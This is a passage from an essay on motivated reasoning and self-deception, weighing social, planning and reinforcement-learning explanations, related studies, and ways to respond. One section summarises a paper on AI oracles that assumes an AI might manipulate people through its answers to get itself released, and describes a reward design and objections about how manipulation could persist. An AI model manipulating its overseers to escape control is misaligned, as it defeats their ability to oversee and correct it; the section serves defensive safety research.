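It is unclear how far these figures apply to people with ordinary stubborn problems. The people in Iwata's sample had serious disabilities and had been referred for treatment. Many such people depend on staff for most of what they want, which gives the staff's reactions unusual power over them. Someone who lives alone and procrastinates over her tax return gets fewer reactions. But she has a career and friendships to protect, and these could reward a problem in ways no one would notice in a fifteen-minute session.

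The method generalizes better than the percentages do. It doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, and it can show that a problem has no social payoff. It also shows that other people's responses can keep a problem going without any self-deception. The man with the toothbrush hit his head again because it had worked once, which doesn't require hiding a motive from himself. Social payoffs could be common even if the elaborate self-deception in Valentine's examples is rare.

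### One more turn

The philosopher Daniel Williams has gone further than Trivers with a theory of "socially adaptive belief". *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (Cardiff University, 2022) argues that many badly mistaken beliefs come from social incentives, and that the traditional explanation, that people deceive themselves to protect their self-image or to feel safe, is largely wrong. People are biased towards beliefs they benefit from spreading, such as flattering ones about themselves and their group, and towards beliefs that advertise their loyalties. They aren't hiding anything when they advertise their loyalties, because this only works if others know what they believe.

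*The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons* suggests why such beliefs can do their holders little harm. Clean water and antibiotics come from centuries of accurate thinking, but people get them whatever they themselves believe. Everybody shares the practical benefits of true beliefs, while a convenient falsehood immediately makes the person who believes it happier or more popular. One commenter objects that, if this were right, people in desperate circumstances would think more accurately than comfortable people, since their mistakes harm them more. The commenter believes the opposite is true.

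John Wentworth argues against the social explanation in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026. Motivated reasoning means working towards a conclusion because one wants it to be true. In Wentworth's example, it is ten in the evening and he has been playing *Civilization*, a turn-based strategy game, since dinner. He knows he should get ready for bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that another half hour won't make much difference. He is obviously fooling himself, even though there is nobody else in the room to convince.

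Wentworth's other example does involve people, but the bias makes a worse impression on them. When someone has plainly done wrong, an apology often makes the best impression, yet people instinctively explain why it wasn't really their fault. Wentworth admits that one could invent a social story for either case, perhaps with an imaginary audience for the game, but he objects that nobody would have predicted these cases from the social theory beforehand. He accepts the theory for some other cases, such as a man who stays two hours too long in an interesting conversation and leaves his partner waiting for a lift. If the man can convince himself that this was reasonable, he will find it easier to convince her.

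The late-night game is also relevant to Valentine's conjecture about resistance. It is a small resisting problem, since each time the player resolves to stop, they find a new excuse to continue, and their own reasoning is part of the problem. The payoff is more of the game. The example fits Valentine's general claim that resisting problems are part of solutions to embedded problems, at least as well as most of Valentine's own cases do. It is evidence only against the claim that the embedded problem is nearly always social. Insomnia also seems to be non-social, but it has no obvious payoff.

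### A planner that fools its partner

Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning was bad for people even in the environment in which they evolved, and he doubts that natural selection has had time to remove it. He argues that humans are probably about the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilization, because otherwise their ancestors would have built one sooner. Their brains were also still changing quickly, so there is no reason to expect that selection had finished refining them.

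On his account, the brain has two systems for judging plans. The older one, which other animals share, favors whatever will feel good soon. The newer one takes into account next week, other people's opinions and what one ought to do. The older system tries different outputs on the newer one, as it does on everything else, until something brings a pleasant result. One output that gets past the newer system is "It's not that bad if I go to bed half an hour late."

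A commenter points out that this should produce bias only where there is an immediate reward. A gambler who thinks his lottery ticket is worth more than it cost gets no immediate reward, unless the pleasure of believing it counts.

In a reply to the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes questions whether the bias needs a special explanation. He compares it to humans' inability to fly, which is the default unless evolution finds a workable route to wings. Byrnes thinks that humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good rather than bad, so their brains will eventually learn to deal with some unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. Anxiety and itches limit the damage by forcing attention onto certain problems, and organisations do something similar when they appoint people to find flaws in their plans. In Byrnes's view, neither solves the problem completely,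 and an elegant fix may not exist.

Scott Alexander reached a similar view from reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever turned out better than expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, somebody visits Lion Country and is mauled, so their brain becomes less inclined to make similar plans. This kind of learning is useful for planning but would be disastrous for eyesight, because someone who felt bad whenever she saw a lion might learn not to see lions. Alexander suggests that vision is somehow protected from it but some other thinking isn't, which would explain why people still see lions but avoid opening letters from the tax office.

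In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers object that being eaten is a much bigger penalty than being frightened, so ordinary learning would keep vision accurate. Scott Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day and never sells. Green arrows please him and red ones depress him, and he suffers no penalty for misreading them, yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green. Alexander also describes walking through a friend's kitchen while on a diet, when he looked for brownies along the edge of the counter but carefully avoided the part where they were most likely to be.

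One reader asked what was wrong with Trivers's explanation that people deceive themselves because they argue more convincingly when they are sincere. Alexander answered that it explains *why* people deceive themselves but not *how*. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and genes make proteins, so it's hard for evolution to encode a specific policy such as "believe what helps you persuade". Evolution doesn't have to encode one if a learning system that the brain needs anyway produces self-serving beliefs as a by-product.

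The two accounts are compatible, but combining them weakens the social one. If the bias is a by-product of how brains choose thoughts, its social uses don't explain why it exists. They could still explain why it is stronger in some situations than in others. Another of Alexander's readers gives a good reason to expect this variation. A lion will eat you whether or not you look at it, but a neighbour who wants to lecture you may have to give up if you never meet his eye. Not knowing something can change what happens when dealing with other people, so avoiding looking is rewarded more often there.

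### What each theory predicts

Most everyday examples fit all of the theories, but the theories predict different things in a few situations. Some of the predictions below are inferences from the theories and don't come from the people who proposed them.

| Situation | Self-deception to influence others | Short-range planner | By-product of choosing pleasant thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever learn what the person believes | Little bias | Bias if it prolongs something pleasant | Bias if the truth is unpleasant |
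| An apology would please everyone and an excuse won't | Apology | Excuse, because admitting fault feels bad now | Excuse, for the same reason |
| The person expects to have to persuade someone | More bias than usual | More bias only if it feels good now | More bias if success is pleasant to imagine |
| Other mammals | Bias only if they read one another's intentions | Little, since they lack the newer planner | Bias much like ours |

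The last row would be the most informative if anyone could fill it in. Wentworth says finding motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much stronger evidence that it is useful, but Byrnes wonders how we could tell whether a mouse was doing it.

The first row is easier to test. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues, including Schwardmann and van der Weele, asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock. People were worse at recognising a pattern when they knew it might mean a shock. Their errors were larger when the pattern was more ambiguous, and paying them more for accuracy didn't significantly reduce the errors. The participants had nobody to persuade, and misreading the pattern didn't protect them from the shock.

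This counts against the view that self-deception exists only to influence others. It also suggests that eyesight is less well protected than Alexander supposed. A blurred pattern leaves more room for wishful thinking than the investor's arrow, which is either red or green.

The third row contains the best evidence for the social theory, but the by-product theory can explain some of it too. Someone who can earn money by convincing a listener that she did well has a new reason to enjoy the thought that she did. A better test would pay one group for convincing a listener that they did well, and pay another group the same amount for having done well. Both groups would want to believe in their success, but only the first would have anyone to persuade. If only the first group became more overconfident, Trivers would be right about the source of the extra confidence.

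Current evidence suggests that people distort their beliefs for private reasons as well as social ones, and that the prospect of persuading somebody can make the distortion worse. This supports Valentine's habit of checking early for a social payoff, but not the assumption that there must be one.

### When a denial counts as a confession

The social theory can be impossible to refute. If a person hides her motive from herself, she will sincerely deny having it. Someone convinced of the theory can then treat her denial as evidence for it, just as they would an admission.

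A denial is only very weak evidence against a hidden motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she has one. If 95% of people with a hidden motive deny it when asked, and 98% of people without one also deny having it, her denial lowers the chance from 50% to about 49%. In general, if a confession would make a hidden motive more likely, a denial must make it less likely, even if only slightly. It is therefore a mistake to count both answers as proof of the motive, and an accuser who would do so learns nothing by asking.

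People with something to hide might still deny it more angrily, but that is a separate claim, and it needs evidence about how angrily innocent people respond to the same accusation.

Valentine's test for oneself has a similar weakness. A person imagines social benefits her problem might bring, and when she finds the right one, she should feel a sudden "Oh, of course", often with a flash of shame. Valentine adds that this happens if her inner privacy is good enough, meaning roughly that she trusts herself to keep the discovery from others. If she feels nothing, the reason could be too little privacy, so the test can never show that her problem has no social benefit.

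A moment of recognition is also evidence of a hidden payoff only if it happens more often when the payoff is real. People are good at inventing motives, so the exercise may turn up a convincing payoff where none exists. If it does so for 95% of the problems that have a payoff and 80% of those that don't, then finding one raises the probability that a problem has a payoff from 50% to only 54%. Nobody has measured the second figure. Researchers could estimate it by giving people made-up motives for problems they really have and recording how often they feel the same recognition.

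A commenter on *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons* calls explanations by status a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning that they work equally well against any belief. Nearly everything people do affects their status somehow, so a critic can always find a status motive, even though the change in status may be a result of the belief and not its cause. The other person in the exchange reasonably replies that the status explanation makes a testable prediction, that each group will admire exactly the traits its own members have. Nietzsche does not fit this prediction, because he had a fine intellect but argued that physical and emotional virtues were superior.

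These theories also apply to the people who propose them, though showing that someone gains from an argument doesn't show that it is wrong. A reader of the Cardiff University post noticed that its list of irrational beliefs, from conspiracies to hierarchies of race, was a good way to signal the right loyalties. Wentworth remarks, half joking, that "motivated reasoning is secretly good for you" is the conclusion a motivated reasoner would most like to reach. He adds that this is a reason to discount such arguments somewhat, but not to dismiss them.

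A claim that a problem has a hidden payoff can be tested if it leads to a prediction. The woman who suspects that her bad evenings get her boyfriend to give in could write down beforehand what she expects. If she is right, the bad evenings should come mostly when he is there and she wants something from him, and seldom when she is alone or has already got her way. If this pattern turns up in, say, 80% of cases with such a payoff and 20% of cases without one, finding it would raise the probability of a payoff from 50% to 80%, and not finding it would lower it from 50% to 20%.

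Even a clear pattern wouldn't settle the question, because he might simply be upsetting her, especially when they want different things. A functional analysis would separate the two explanations by keeping him there and changing only how he responds. For some weeks, he could give in to her requests equally often whether she was calm or in tears. If he was simply upsetting her, the bad evenings would continue at about the same rate, but if she was getting something from them, they should become less frequent. She would probably have to agree to the test without knowing which weeks he had chosen, since knowing could affect how she felt.

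## Choosing a response

Suppose the woman has fewer bad evenings when her boyfriend stops giving in to them. She now has good evidence that they were helping her get her way, but she still wants to get her way and has just lost the method that worked.

She could respond to an embedded problem in four ways. She can separate her thinking from the situation to look at it honestly. She can keep her forecasts away from whatever they would affect. If more than one belief would come true once she held it, she can choose between them. Or she can leave the problem alone. Looking honestly comes first because it makes the other three easier to do well.

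### Valentine's three steps

*Irrationality is Socially Strategic* recommends keeping insights about yourself private at first, then looking for the problem's social benefit, then changing the incentives. This is meant to let you consciously deal with the problem more as the entomologist deals with her ants.

The man who has hidden his attraction to men from himself because his neighbours would condemn it can't start by asking what would let him admit that he is gay. Asking that is nearly the same as admitting it. Valentine has him ask a more general question: if he had some truly awful desire, how could he become aware of it without immediately revealing it to others? He doesn't check whether he has one. The imagined desire has to seem awful because that is how the real one looks to him now. He might decide to wait a month before telling anyone what he learns, and to prepare an answer for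 people who ask. Once he trusts this arrangement, he should stop the exercise, because Valentine doesn't want people to talk themselves into approving of things that really are bad.

He can then ask what advantage he gets from hating gay people and may realise that it protects him from his neighbours' suspicion. Finally, he changes his situation. Valentine thinks he should probably move somewhere more tolerant or, if he can't, try to make his own circle more tolerant while keeping his orientation private.

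The comparison below uses the earlier invented figures to estimate his average loss from knowing and from not knowing in two cases. In the first, he gets better at privacy, which would lower his chance of detection when he knows from 0.5 to 0.2. In the second, he finds a milder group, which would reduce his loss from exclusion from 10 to 4.

| Situation | Knowing | Not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4 |
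| Better privacy | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4 |
| Milder group | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.1 × 4 + 3 = 3.4 |
| Better privacy in a very harsh town | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.1 × 100 + 3 = 13 |

In the original town, either change is enough to make it better for him to know. In the very harsh town, the same privacy isn't enough, because he would have to get his chance of detection below 0.13, barely above the 0.1 he faces when he doesn't know. So privacy alone is least likely to work for the people in most danger. Valentine also thinks that a man who stays among hostile neighbours may not trust his privacy to last, and may start to doubt what he discovered, however clear it once was. Valentine therefore treats privacy as temporary, and wants people to arrange their lives so that it wouldn't matter if their thoughts leaked.

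Valentine doesn't recommend lying, partly because lying gives you a new reason to deceive yourself. According to the post, it is usually enough to say that you have noticed something big and are keeping it private for now. In this man's town, saying that could be quite revealing. He would do better to routinely decline personal questions, whether or not he has anything to hide. Valentine also mentions this option, which is called "glomarization" after a ship about which the CIA would neither confirm nor deny anything.

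People may not need to keep their insights private from everybody. Valentine criticizes people in therapy who share each new insight immediately, because they can't let themselves discover anything that would spoil their social strategies. But Susan found out what her overeating was for while talking to a therapist, and Tom found out what his temper was for while talking to two psychologists. Neither listener had any part in what the behavior gained them. It was probably safe for Susan to tell her therapist something she couldn't yet have told her mother.

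People can also change their incentives without moving house. Valentine describes a wife who suddenly dislikes a young woman after seeing her flirt with her husband. The wife believes people would think her insecure if she seemed threatened, so she hides even from herself that she feels that way. Valentine suggests that she make a habit of telling her husband that the young woman keeps turning the conversation to herself, and adding that she may be noticing this only because of the flirting. She can still criticise the young woman this way, and if people admire her self-awareness, she no longer has to hide that she feels threatened. However, less generous friends might still conclude that she is insecure. Valentine advises her to practise first on subjects where she feels less threatened.

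The woman with the bad evenings has an easier task because only one other person is involved. If her boyfriend listens just as readily when she calmly says what she wants, she can get her way about as often without being miserable.

### Telling people about a plan

One of Valentine's smaller examples is somebody who keeps joining a gym and giving up. If they enjoy the camaraderie of each new start, the "social accountability" they seek may be why they never stick to it. Valentine suggests starting again without telling anyone, but admits that this isn't always the right move for exercise. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether telling people about a goal helps.

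In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues asked 49 psychology students to write down two things they intended to do for their studies in the next week. The experimenter read some of the students' intentions, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. She told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and that she would throw it away. Students whose intentions nobody had read later reported acting on them on 2.7 days of the week, compared with 1.9 days for those whose intentions she had read.

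That was the students' own account of their week, so the next experiments measured what people did. In one, law students who had said they would make the best use of opportunities to study had about 45 minutes to work on legal cases. They worked for an average of 45.7 minutes if nobody had looked at their answer, and 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had. In another, students who intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions could watch a 40-minute one. Among those most committed to becoming clinical psychologists, students watched for 39 minutes if nobody had noticed their intention and 28 minutes if someone had. Less committed students watched for about 31 minutes either way.

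Gollwitzer and colleagues think that recognition gives people some of what they want before they reach their goal. A student who wants to be a lawyer feels like one when others hear about her plans, so she has less need to carry them out. In their last experiment, law students who had told a small group about their career plans rated themselves as closer to being a jurist than students who hadn't. All four experiments were small, and the 11-minute gap comes from only about 13 people.

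Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, found what looks like the opposite. They combined 138 studies, with nearly 20,000 participants, in which researchers randomly assigned some people to track their progress towards a goal. Tracking improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.55 when people tracked their progress in public, 0.47 when they reported it to somebody, and only 0.19 when they kept it private.

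These results can both be right. Gollwitzer's students were recognized for an intention, and most had no reason to think anyone would check whether they acted on it. Harkin's participants had to show their progress, so their audience could not give them credit in advance. The goals also differed. Gollwitzer's effect appeared only in strongly committed people whose goals were part of who they wanted to become, while all but one of Harkin's studies were about health.

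Harkin's figures for public and private tracking also come from comparing different studies. No one randomly assigned people to public or private tracking, so the studies with public tracking may have had better results for some other reason.

Someone going back to the gym could therefore keep quiet about the plan and report only the visits, preferably to someone who won't be especially kind about missed ones. Neither set of studies tested Valentine's main advice about privacy, because that advice concerns motives people hide from themselves, and the studies didn't look for any.

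### Keeping a forecast from what it affects

Stopping a belief from affecting the thing it is about is sometimes easier than changing anybody's incentives. Researchers do this in blind trials, where participants, or the people assessing them, don't know who is getting the treatment. Harkin and colleagues found smaller effects in studies where participants and experimenters were blind, which suggests that some of the benefit in the other studies came from people expecting to benefit.

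Blinding prevents only the bias that depends on the hidden information. A teacher who marks exams with the names hidden can't mark a pupil down because she expects him to do badly, but she has been teaching him all year, and her expectations may have affected his performance during that time.

Sealing a forecast, as the election forecaster could, makes it useless to anyone who wants it before the event. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way around this for artificial intelligence. Its "oracle" is an AI that can only answer questions, and is unrelated to the reflective oracles of logic. Such an AI can still affect the world through its answers, and a clever one might use them to manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the AI wants to escape and that some answer would persuade people to let it out.

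In their design, chance decides whether anyone reads an answer. Most of the time people do read it, but only after the AI has received a reward of zero and its turn has ended. Occasionally nobody reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits to see what happens, and rewards the AI for accuracy. The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where *F* is the quantity people asked about, *o* is the AI's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule under which an honest estimate earns the most on average, such as minus the squared error. *I*_E is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise. The AI can earn something only when nobody reads the answer, and in that case the answer can't influence *F*. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads what it says. An answer that talked people into releasing it would earn nothing.

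Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. So a company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where nobody read the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others, because it was predicting what the companies would have made if nobody had read the predictions.

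For this company, 10.5 is also a self-confirming prediction, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An AI that earned its reward when people read its answers would have a reason to predict 10.5, and the prediction would be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design gives up that accuracy. This suits a government that wants to know how a company would do without the publicity, but an investor who will read the forecast along with everyone else would prefer 10.5.

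The design has other drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the AI must be asked 10,000 questions to learn from 100 of them. People also have to find out the true answer in the unread cases, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test it without having seen the prediction. And when an answer goes unread, people mustn't ask a second AI the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

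In the discussion *Oracle paper*, a reader objected that an AI could give the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody read it. The reply was that the AI optimizes only for the reward on the current question, so it has no incentive to plan ahead. That answers the objection if the AI does work this way, but a commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* thinks this may be hard to ensure.

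When people have to hear the forecast, it is sometimes possible to ask a question whose best answer stays the best once they know it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question "top answer preserving". Suppose a candidate is heading for 60% of the vote, but hearing this makes her supporters complacent and she gets 56%. A forecast that she would win is still right, even though the forecast of 60% is wrong. Asking which stock will rise most next week is much riskier, since investors may buy whichever one the forecaster names.

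None of this helps a singer who wants an honest estimate of her chances, since she can't hide her own belief from herself. But a friend could write down the odds before each audition and keep them in an envelope until the end of the season. She would then have a record to learn from that hadn't affected her singing, provided that the friend hadn't revealed the odds by how they acted around her.

### Choosing which belief to make true

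A forecast can't settle some questions, even in private, because more than one answer would come true if believed. The woman at the chasm, for example, is right whether she believes she will fall or land.

In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon (2024) argues that such cases call for something other than an ordinary belief. In an early test session for workshops on reasoning, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed, so that she could compare a world where it was true with one where it was false. They wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". At the time she thought they didn't understand what a belief was. She now thinks they were doing something different but also useful, which English speakers call "believing in".

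Salamon compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect. She compares believing in something to backing a project on Kickstarter, a website where projects collect the money people pledge only if the pledges reach a target. Believing in a bakery means putting effort into it and expecting more effort to be worthwhile. It would be a mistake for her to favour an outcome in her predictions because she likes it, but she should favour good outcomes over bad ones when deciding what to put effort into.

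Believing in a goal doesn't require predicting success. Salamon may believe in finishing a difficult email in three hours although she expects it to take longer. The three-hour target helps her decide how long to spend on a sentence. Ten hours would be a worse guide, even if it were the better prediction. She played difficult games for about 20 hours before she learned to try wholeheartedly to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't.

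This could help the woman who never asks for a raise because she expects to ask badly. She could decide to put effort into asking, say three times in the next two years. She could still keep whatever odds she thinks are right, since convincing herself that it will go well would be difficult and might not be honest. Asking would give her evidence about how it goes, which she could never get while she used her expectations as a reason not to ask.

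The bank is harder because one depositor can't change the outcome. If everyone else expects the bank to fail and she leaves her money in, she will probably lose it. A pledge that works like Kickstarter's could help. Each depositor would promise to leave their money in, but the promise would bind them only if at least 60% of depositors signed. If that many did, each would have a good reason to expect the bank to survive, and the expectation would be accurate. In a real bank run, though, there might not be time to collect the signatures.

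Valentine says in a comment that the post originally had a whole section on this subject. Valentine thinks people need to be able to switch deliberately from one self-fulfilling belief to another, especially when they can't separate their thinking from the situation. Without that skill, noticing a bad possibility can make it more likely, so people are better off not noticing it. A depositor who knows how to organise a pledge, for example, can safely think about a bank run.

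But many people who would like to choose a belief are in the singer's position. Her reaction function has only one accurate belief, 0.4, and if she "chooses" 0.9, she is deceiving herself. When others are involved, Salamon's test for telling choice from deception is whether a statement would still have its effect if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it. A chief executive who says "this is the plan I'm putting everything into, and here is why it might work" passes, but one who tries to raise more investment by saying the company can't fail does not.

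It is easy to lose track of the distinction. One reviewer of the post, who finds the idea helpful, illustrated it with a friend who manages large projects partly because he has "delusion on his side". Another reviewer thinks that believing in something is just an ordinary belief that effort will pay off, combined with a public declaration of support. That seems about right, and doesn't make the idea less useful. The same reviewer thinks that telling yourself you'll finish in three hours is plain motivated reasoning. This applies to someone who starts to expect to finish in three hours, which Salamon says she doesn't.

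Salamon also thinks people should often do their believing-in publicly, whereas Valentine recommends privacy. A dance party won't start unless people can see that others want to dance, so someone has to announce a project that depends on other people. An author can write a novel mostly alone, and if she tells everyone how strongly she believes in it, she is doing much the same thing as Gollwitzer's law students.

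### Leaving it alone

Sometimes the solution a problem supports is worth more than getting rid of the problem, as it may have been for Freud's workman. Valentine allows for this when people know about the trade-off, but it can also be true when they don't.

A commenter under *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* worries about people who give up "load-bearing copes", for example through meditation, and suffer for it. The commenter has only vaguely heard such stories, but Valentine has a first-hand one.

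In 2019 Valentine taught a very early version of this material to a fairly large group. It was, in Valentine's words, "more like a frontal assault on self-deception", and took almost no account of what the self-deception might be for. Many attendees had intense experiences, and Valentine says most of the effects over the following year were extremely positive. But one woman who had been suicidal before became suicidal again in the weeks after the lecture, while people around her were pressing her to use the tools. She struggled for months and recovered after everyone backed off, mostly by distracting herself from the possibility of using them.

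Valentine blames the pressure more than the tools, and warns against forming groups whose members push one another to get rid of their protected problems. The timing supports this, but one case can't separate the effects of the two, and the only account comes from the person who taught the material. Valentine's theory does predict that pressure would be harmful. If a person's friends keep asking what she has discovered, she has no privacy, and if they also disapprove of self-deception, it becomes more dangerous for her to find any.

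The harm also makes Valentine's larger hope look riskier. Valentine imagines a community whose members lose their stubborn problems simply by spending time in it, but such a community would need to be very good at leaving people alone.

Valentine says that the present version is much harder to misuse, but has tested it only a little on people in very difficult social situations. The rest of the support is also anecdotal. Valentine and some others often use the three steps and find them powerful, but the post says they aren't a complete method and might point some readers in the wrong direction. Other anecdotes in the discussion are harder to evaluate. For example, one commenter reports that a friend's stress-induced circulation problem went away when he walked into the room, because she knew he would just tell her to stop. Nobody has compared people who use the three steps with people who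 don't. Anyone with a history of suicidal thoughts should talk to a clinician before trying them.

Leaving a problem alone is an odd choice for somebody who is deceiving himself, because he can't weigh a motive he doesn't know about. A friend who has guessed the truth can sometimes weigh it for him, and may notice when the false belief is about to do much more harm, for example because the man is engaged to a woman he doesn't desire. Until something like that happens, the friend can do more good by making it obvious that the man would be welcome either way than by telling him the truth.

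### Signs that a response has worked

A flash of insight doesn't show that anything has changed. A good month doesn't either, because people tend to try a remedy when things are at their worst. If a couple quarrel twice a month on average and try something new after a month with five quarrels, they can expect about two the next month even if the remedy is useless. They need to decide beforehand what they will count, and keep counting long enough to include some ordinary months.

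What people track also affects what changes. Harkin and colleagues found that tracking a behaviour changed that behaviour but had no reliable effect on its results, while tracking results changed the results but had no reliable effect on any single behaviour. A woman who wants to be fitter and counts her visits to the gym may go more often without getting much fitter.

If a problem served a need, it should stay away without continued effort once that need is met in another way. Someone who has to keep working to prevent a relapse has probably left the need unmet. A new problem can also come to serve the same need. If Susan lost weight and then got into debt, and her family worried about the debt as they had about her weight, she would still be getting their attention by worrying them.

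Valentine's sign of success is that privacy is no longer necessary. The man could check this by asking himself whether he would mind a new neighbour finding out. A depositor who has switched beliefs needs to check instead whether her new belief is as accurate as the old one was. If she and the others now give their banks a 90% chance of surviving, about nine in ten should survive. If only six in ten do, they have persuaded themselves of something false, and the next pledge will be harder to fill.
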